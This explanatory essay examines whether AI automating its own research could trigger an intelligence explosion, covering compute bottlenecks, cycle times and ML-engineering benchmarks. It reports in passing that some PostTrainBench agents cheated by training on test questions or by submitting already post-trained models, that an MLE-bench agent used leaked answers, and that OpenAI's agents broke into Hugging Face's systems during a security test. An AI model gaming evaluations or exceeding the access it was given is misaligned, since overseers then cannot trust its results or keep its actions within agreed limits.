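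Cunningham and Shetty's model is a simple metaphor, and the limit it places on agents may be less firm than it sounds. Agents sometimes find improvements that people have missed for years, and a discovery made low on the tree can bring higher branches within reach. For example, a faster training method makes it practical to test ideas that were previously too expensive. But the historical estimates cannot settle whether agents face such a limit, because they come from periods when people did the research and could work on both easy and hard problems. Returns measured for human researchers may be a poor guide to what many copies of one AI model can achieve.

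## Computing power for experiments

The Jones law has only one input, research labour, so it implies that a sealed system can always speed up research by running more copies of itself. In practice, the copies would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments, and adding more copies would achieve little if most were already waiting for a turn.

AI researchers rely on experiments because they can rarely predict from theory how a change will affect a large model. To test a new training method, they train one model with it and another without it, and compare the two. They often repeat this at several sizes, since an improvement in a small model may shrink or disappear in a larger one.

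### How AI companies use their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this, roughly $500 million, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Its training would have cost roughly $400 million if it used 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, which are values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges.

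These figures are rough. The spending total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The other $4.5 billion covers more than experiments, since companies also use research compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release.

The pattern also appears at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers smaller than OpenAI. Both disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared it with the estimated cost of training their released models.

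| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model. Because these are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, they probably understate how much of the computation goes into final runs.

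Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. It also estimates that research and development took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though OpenAI did not give the share itself.

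Full automation would leave far fewer experiments per researcher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of about 20 million top researchers, once AI systems reach that level at today's running costs. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If 20 million AI researchers shared the half of OpenAI's chips that goes to research and development, there would be more than 20 of them for each H100.

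### How far labour can replace compute

Whether 20 million researchers with so few chips would make much faster progress than a few thousand people do now depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits research.

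The standard formula for combining two inputs in this way gives research effort as

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the compute for experiments, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 10. With σ at 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, so research effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so effort always stays below 2. The table shows how quickly the three cases diverge.

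| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a system whose efficiency determines how many researchers it can run. If σ is above 1, compute no longer limits progress in the long run, and progress accelerates under the same condition as before, λ > β. If σ is 1, only the labour part of research effort grows, so with equal weights on labour and compute, the returns to research effort must exceed 2 instead of 1. If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a human team of fixed size could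 then produce an explosion without AI.

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration on fixed chips, but it still allows a few years of very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that rate, a decade of progress would take four months. Research effort would approach this limit slowly. With equal weights on labour and compute, even a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort only about tenfold.

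### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies' response should show how readily they replaced one with the other.

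The simpler version of their model, in which researchers need compute but the size of the leading models makes no difference, gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop a software-only explosion.

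In the other version, researchers need experiments close to the scale of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu measured the number of these experiments by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

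The answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the leading model comes to need ten times as much of it, an experiment of fixed size costs half as much, but an experiment at the frontier costs five times as much. Suppose the company also starts to spend a larger share of its budget on compute. If its researchers need compute of any kind, the company has switched towards the input that became cheaper, as it would if the inputs were substitutes. If they need frontier experiments, the company is spending more on them even though they became more expensive, which suggests that it cannot do without them.

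The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much research compute each company used, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI combined the figures behind that ratio because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "research" from "training". Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true one stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed. The frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and the model is meant to measure how that number relates to the other input.

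The other data are weak too. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu tried several alternatives. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the simpler version's estimate to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1, while the original estimate was above it.

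Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each version. The simpler one uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is a good reason to distrust 2.58, though it does not make −0.10 reliable. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

Even accurate data from these years would not show how well researchers would manage with almost no compute each. Compute per employee was rising fast, and companies found good uses for it. Automated research on a fixed number of chips would instead make compute per researcher fall, possibly by a factor of thousands.

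### Ways around a shortage of chips

Better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need, and Forethought notes that they have done so before. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, because neither input has become scarcer. Progress then accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, as it would if compute were no obstacle.

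This reply fails if experiments have to grow with frontier models. When a company finds a more efficient training method, it usually builds a more capable model with the same number of chips or more. A near-frontier experiment then still takes the same share of the chips, so the company can't run more of them. More efficient code also leaves that share unchanged, since it speeds up both the experiment and the final run. A sealed system has no competitors, so it could keep its successors modest and use the freed chips for more experiments, but it would then be slower to turn its discoveries into a more capable researcher.

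Another way to save compute is to run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale predicts the result at full scale, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed saving raises the number of experiments once but doesn't remove the bottleneck. To keep up with a growing number of researchers, the system would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Chan and colleagues say researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

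AI systems doing research might also choose better experiments. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If one idea in 20 normally succeeds, a researcher who can pick ideas that succeed one time in five will make four times as many discoveries with the same compute. Perfect judgement would yield 20 times as many, which is the limit as long as each idea still needs one test. So intelligence can replace a lot of compute at first, but much less later.

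Some improvements, such as faster code, need hardly any compute to test. Chan and colleagues also suggest that research could shift towards approaches that rely less on compute, including work that needs no experiments. This would suit a sealed system well, but a system that made the shift only because other research had come to need too much compute would miss improvements that only large experiments can find.

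### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the most valuable improvements of the past decade would have looked unimpressive in small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traces the rise in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, reports experiments in which researchers replaced the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with older alternatives. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of less than two, and all of them together by less than ten. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

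The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. Extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was a factor of 352.

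A change in how developers divided their compute also mattered more at large scale. An influential 2020 rule led them to make models too large for the amount of training text, and a 2022 correction increased model size and training text in equal proportion. At 2023 levels of compute, the correction produced a further 3.7-fold gain. This change and the previous one together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the total gain over the same years could be only about 20-fold.

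The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the factor considerably. But the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction. The study covers only the first stage of training and did not test the effect of better data, so it provides little evidence about many of the recent improvements in how models reason or use tools.

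If the finding is broadly right, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from buying more chips. The researchers illustrate this with a series of transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. As compute grows, their efficiency relative to an LSTM, an older design, rises by about 63% a year, while they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms seem to improve rapidly even though nobody in the example discovers anything after the start.

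A sealed system would lose this kind of growth as soon as its supply of chips stopped growing, though its existing algorithms would keep the advantages they have at its present scale. It would also have trouble finding new algorithms of the same type. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, its research compute would be enough for about nine more sets of final training runs, with none left for smaller experiments. It could not test thousands of ideas at full scale, and small tests might lead it to reject the best ones.

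In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how severe this could be. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme model, efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute available. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing, so automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms that the system lacks the chips to use.

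Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year and had little incentive to look for others. A system with fixed chips would have a strong incentive to search for algorithms that suit those chips. Past progress may therefore be better evidence of what companies wanted than of what such algorithms could achieve. However, no track record supports this possibility, whereas experiments support the link between past gains and growing compute. Chan and colleagues accept that this link probably makes existing estimates of the returns to research effort too high.

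### Experiments that would measure σ

Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials. In the most direct design, described by Cunningham and colleagues, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and then compare their progress. Researchers would not have to guess from past spending why companies bought what they did, but the trial would be expensive.

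Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes. One is to replace some of the human labour with AI agents. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could estimate their team's progress accurately enough to tell these apart. A larger change would make the differences easier to detect, and taking chips away is easier than hiring ten times as many people. A team with a tenth of its usual compute would keep about 18% of its research effort if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1 and 43% if σ is 2.

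Trials with AI agents could vary the amount of labour much more widely, because a company can run one copy of an agent or a thousand. However, in the apple-picking model, copies of one agent soon run out of improvements they can find. Their progress would then level off even with unlimited chips, and an experimenter might mistake a shortage of ideas for a shortage of compute. The experimenter could check by giving some of the stalled groups more chips and seeing whether they start to make progress again.

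In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment among the data they wanted AI companies to produce. The same month, Chan and colleagues called the evidence on compute mixed and proposed that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Those reports would replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, though they would not be enough on their own to measure σ.

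## The time each cycle takes

Even a system with plenty of chips has to finish building its successor before the successor can help with the research. The generation time is the length of one cycle of self-improvement. People often overlook it because they measure progress by doubling time, which combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but it uses its gains to improve the research twice as often.

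The Jones law leaves out this delay. It assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, progress comes in steps, because the same model does the research until a better one is ready.

### When growth can reach infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out how these steps affect growth. If every cycle takes at least a month, a system can complete at most 12 cycles in a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount to its capability, so its capability at the end of the year is still finite. To reach infinite capability by a certain date, the system would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then, so its cycles would have to keep getting shorter, quickly enough for all of them to fit in the time available.

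Let Aₙ be capability after n cycles and Tₙ the time that the nth cycle takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The Zeno condition: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- The boundlessness condition: Aₙ eventually exceeds any number, however large.

When both the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition hold, the system completes infinitely many cycles in a finite time and passes every level of capability. If the Zeno condition fails, it completes only finitely many cycles by any given date. Its capability never exceeds some ceiling if the boundlessness condition fails, even after infinitely many cycles.

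Boundlessness is fairly easy to satisfy mathematically, since adding the same small amount in every cycle is enough. The Zeno condition is stricter because it requires the lengths of the cycles to have a finite sum. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … months shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date even if each cycle multiplies it by an enormous number. Cycles of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … months add up to only about 1.64 months, so a fixed gain per cycle is enough to produce infinite growth within that time.

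Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed minimum generation time. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current value. Over five cycles, it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite after one unit of time. In discrete cycles it always stays finite, but it still passes three million by the fifth. Ord makes a similar point about much milder growth: if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

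### Solomonoff's example with a minimum cycle

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, successive doublings of processor speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new processor.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, three-month minimum |
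|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 63 |
| 20 | just under 48 | 93 |

The versions with and without a minimum are the same for the first 45 months. After four years, the version with a minimum has processors 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This is very fast but ordinary exponential growth.

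Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go the same way. Progress would speed up while the generation time fell, continue exponentially at a faster rate once the generation time could fall no further, and flatten out as capability approached some limit. During the acceleration, monthly growth might rise from 10% to 20% to 30%. Growth rates can rise like this forever without capability becoming infinite at any date, though an observer might conclude that the curve was heading for infinity.

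A fixed cycle time limits how fast improvements can compound, and adding researchers would not remove that limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop in which improvements add to research capability only after a delay. His "reproduction number" R compares the strength of this feedback with how quickly research gets harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle, but by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research the system does. With an illustrative R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small advantage could grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold. Burtsev's result applies to small changes around an existing course of progress.

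### Fast loops and slow loops

An AI company runs several improvement loops at once. Ord gives cycle times ranging from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, through months for improving the first stage of a model's training, to decades for developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Programs that rewrite code in a sandbox are near the fast end. Karpathy's agent trained a small model for five minutes per attempt, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours per iteration.

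A loop that takes one minute could run 1,440 times a day. But Ord expects a loop that changes only the scaffold to run out of gains quickly, which is consistent with the results of the sandboxed experiments. Larger gains require training new models, which takes much longer.

The six models with the most training compute in Epoch AI's table of training times, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, each took between 89 and 104 days to train. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its training took 90 days, compared with 95 for GPT-4. Developers had far more computing power by then, and they used it to train more capable models in about the same time.

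Comparable figures for the newest models are hard to find. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, with more than 100,000 chips, but the length of the run can't be worked out from the number of chips alone. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would fill this gap.

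There is also a limit on how long a training run is worth continuing. A company that wants a model by a certain date has to start a longer run earlier, with older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length T is roughly proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at about threefold a year and in chip performance per dollar at 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of roughly six to 14 months. If AI squeezed ten years of algorithmic progress into one while the chips stayed the same, the best length would fall to about 33 days. Faster progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their runs.

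### The rest of the cycle

Training takes up only part of each cycle. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, although a training run took about three months. Releases have since come closer together, at least at OpenAI, which brought out GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later. But release dates are a poor measure of how long each generation takes, because companies work on several models at once and a new release may be an existing base model with further training. Staff can also use a model in their research before the public gets it.

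Before the main training run, researchers run experiments to decide what to put into it. Epoch AI notes that companies spend the research compute for a model several months before its release. How much extra chips shorten this stage depends on whether the experiments can run at the same time. With enough chips, a team can run 100 independent week-long experiments in a week. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the same 100 take almost two years, and extra chips help only if they make each experiment shorter.

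Testing adds more time at the end. Some Nvidia employees had tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Safety work can take longer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. It then held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

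Such delays do not necessarily leave the chips idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. The restrictions slowed the loop that depended on OpenAI's best model, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall in chip use.

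### Steps left to people

Suppose that people do all the work in a cycle, and AI then takes over 80% of it and does that part ten times faster. The remaining 20% takes as long as before, so the cycle takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, and the whole is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the whole would still be only five times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

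1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Anthropic says it has already seen the effect in its work, where human review of code has become a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model.

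The best reply is that the 20% can change. As models improve, they can take over more of the work that used to need people, which raises the limit.

| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Limit if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this judgement, but suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. It cites a test in which newer models more often proposed a better next step than the one its researchers had taken. However, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had taken a wrong turn, so the test is better evidence of improvement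 than of good overall judgement.

Amdahl's law overstates the speedup if it is applied only to people's working hours, because each cycle also includes time spent waiting for computation to finish. In a hypothetical 300-day cycle, 200 days of work are followed by a 100-day training run. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, people's share takes 40 days, AI's takes 16 and training still takes 100. The cycle then takes 156 days, only 1.9 times faster than before. Even if AI did all the work instantly, the cycle would still last 100 days. An isolated system would not have to wait for people, but its cycle would still take at least 100 days unless it found a way to shorten the training run.

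### How short training could become

A developer could shorten training by using better algorithms. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can produce an equally capable model in half the time. Forethought uses this to argue that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Its rough central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the retraining time as well takes one more doubling, for a total of about six.

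That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a more sudden case, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. Software efficiency doubles every two to six weeks at first, depending on the scenario. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
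|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With training runs of today's length, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its model leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a finished AI. Those could make the early stages faster than in the table.

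All three columns reach infinity because the model sets no minimum on the time needed to turn a better algorithm into a better AI. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists and expects it to end this kind of growth early. Neither side has a measured value for it. Matching GPT-2 now takes much less training time than it once did, which shows that training can become much faster, but a self-improving system has to train something better than itself.

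A sealed system would have to choose between speed and capability each time its algorithms improved. Halving the length of a 100-day training run seven times would cut it to less than a day, but this would use up a 128-fold gain in efficiency, leaving the last successor no more capable than the original model.

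## Benchmarks of machine-learning engineering

A self-improving system has to find faster ways to train before it can shorten its training runs. Benchmarks give some idea of how well AI agents do this kind of work today. The ones below set a fixed goal and compute the score automatically, so they test the parts of the loop in which an agent writes code, runs it and checks the result. Agents have improved greatly on them since 2024. When code has plenty of room for improvement, the best agents now speed it up more than a skilled person does in a working day, but they have made little further improvement to code that people had already spent two years optimising.

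### Contests, replications and post-training

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. An agent normally gets 24 hours and one mid-range Nvidia chip. Its score is the share of contests in which it would have earned at least a bronze medal on the human leaderboard. The top 40% win medals in contests with fewer than 250 teams, and the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more. In the original 2024 paper, the best agent reached medal level in 16.9% of contests. By February 2026, the highest score on the benchmark's own leaderboard was 77.8%.

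That record is somewhat inflated. Some contests accidentally reveal test answers, and the team behind the top entry acknowledged that its agent used such leaks. In one contest, for example, entrants predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI lists four contests with leaks, but they make up only about 5% of the benchmark, so they can't explain the whole lead over the best entries with no declared leaks, which scored 61.3%.

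Both scaffolds and models contributed to the rise. A newer scaffold, R&D-Agent, raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 17.1% to 22.4%. With GPT-5, the same scaffold scored 35.1% in half the running time.

*When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article about this benchmark, warns against comparing agents' medal rates with those of people on Kaggle, partly because Kaggle does not award medals in every type of contest. Some of the contests also date from 2013, so an agent can use methods that had not been invented then, and its model may have been trained on descriptions of the winning solutions.

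In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning their scores came close to 100%. Researchers often have to reproduce earlier work before improving on it, but a successful reproduction contains no new idea.

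Agents have further to go in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four small base models and seven tests. For each combination of model and test, the agent had ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score. It could use the internet but got no starting code or training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model to write code, using 203,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, so Claude started again with 20,000. The final model solved 37% of the problems, up from none, and the calls to Claude cost less than $5.

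The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. The table gives average scores across the four models, in per cent.

| Test | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
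| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The base models did badly partly because they often answered in the wrong format. On the multiple-choice science test they scored 8.5%, when guessing would have scored 25%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the average to 18.1%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's lead over that figure came from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formed command for another program. On programming and school mathematics, ten hours of training raised scores less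 than the worked examples did.

On function calling, some agents beat the developers. One raised Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. The developers had used far more computing power, but they wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to do well on one test. Other high scores came from agents that cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that the developers had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating and gave any run it flagged the base model's score.

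### Time horizons

How agents compare with people depends on how much time or money each has. According to METR (2026), agents outperformed people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones in both RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning problems from METR, and PaperBench (2025), in which agents replicate published papers. The agents tested are long out of date, but METR has since found a similar pattern in newer ones.

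METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them. The longer the task, the less often the model succeeds. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both lengths are the time a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner. In figures that Anthropic quotes, the 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It has recently doubled about every four months, and the trend for the 80% horizon looks the same.

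A long 50% horizon does not mean that a model is reliable. Suppose that its success rate on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. (METR fits a curve of this type but lets its steepness vary.) A model with a 12-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of three hours, and it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. If someone has to check every result, 50% may be good enough. If the agent has to complete many steps in a row without supervision, it is far too low.

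The longest time horizons are the least certain because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is "at least" 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Suppose, for example, an estimate depended on ten 16-hour tasks and the curve above. A model that solved seven of them would have a horizon of 37 hours. One more success would raise it to 64 hours, and another to 144. One or two lucky attempts could therefore change the estimate more than a new generation of models would. All three estimates are also well beyond the length of the longest task. METR could fix this with longer tasks, but it would have to time people doing them, and timing even one person on a month-long task is expensive.

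METR points out two further weaknesses in the measure. Each attempt counts only as a pass or a fail, so the measure doesn't distinguish a slight improvement from a large one. It also doesn't fully specify how much computing power or money an agent may use. This mattered little with earlier agents, which stopped making progress long before they had cost as much as a person, but it matters more now that some agents continue to improve at that level of spending.

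### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, which avoids the problem of pass-or-fail scoring. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

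The word is reasonable for this task, but comparing 52 with 4 overstates the difference. Speed-ups multiply, so it is better to count doublings. The person doubles the speed twice and Claude doubles it 5.7 times, almost three times as many. The person's figure also covers no more than a working day. Anthropic does not estimate how far someone would get in a month, and the same account does not give the length or cost of Claude's runs.

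Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. For example, code that uses only 5% of the chips' capacity could become ten times as fast and still leave half of that capacity unused. Few companies would run their most expensive training on such inefficient code.

Comparing models is more useful, since every model gets the same test. In eleven months, the speed-up rose from threefold to 52-fold, or from 1.6 doublings to 5.7. But training code is one part of a wider set of skills. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) lists six internal tests of AI research, which also cover writing low-level code for chips, forecasting time series and building a compiler.

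### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters until it reaches a fixed level of text prediction. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

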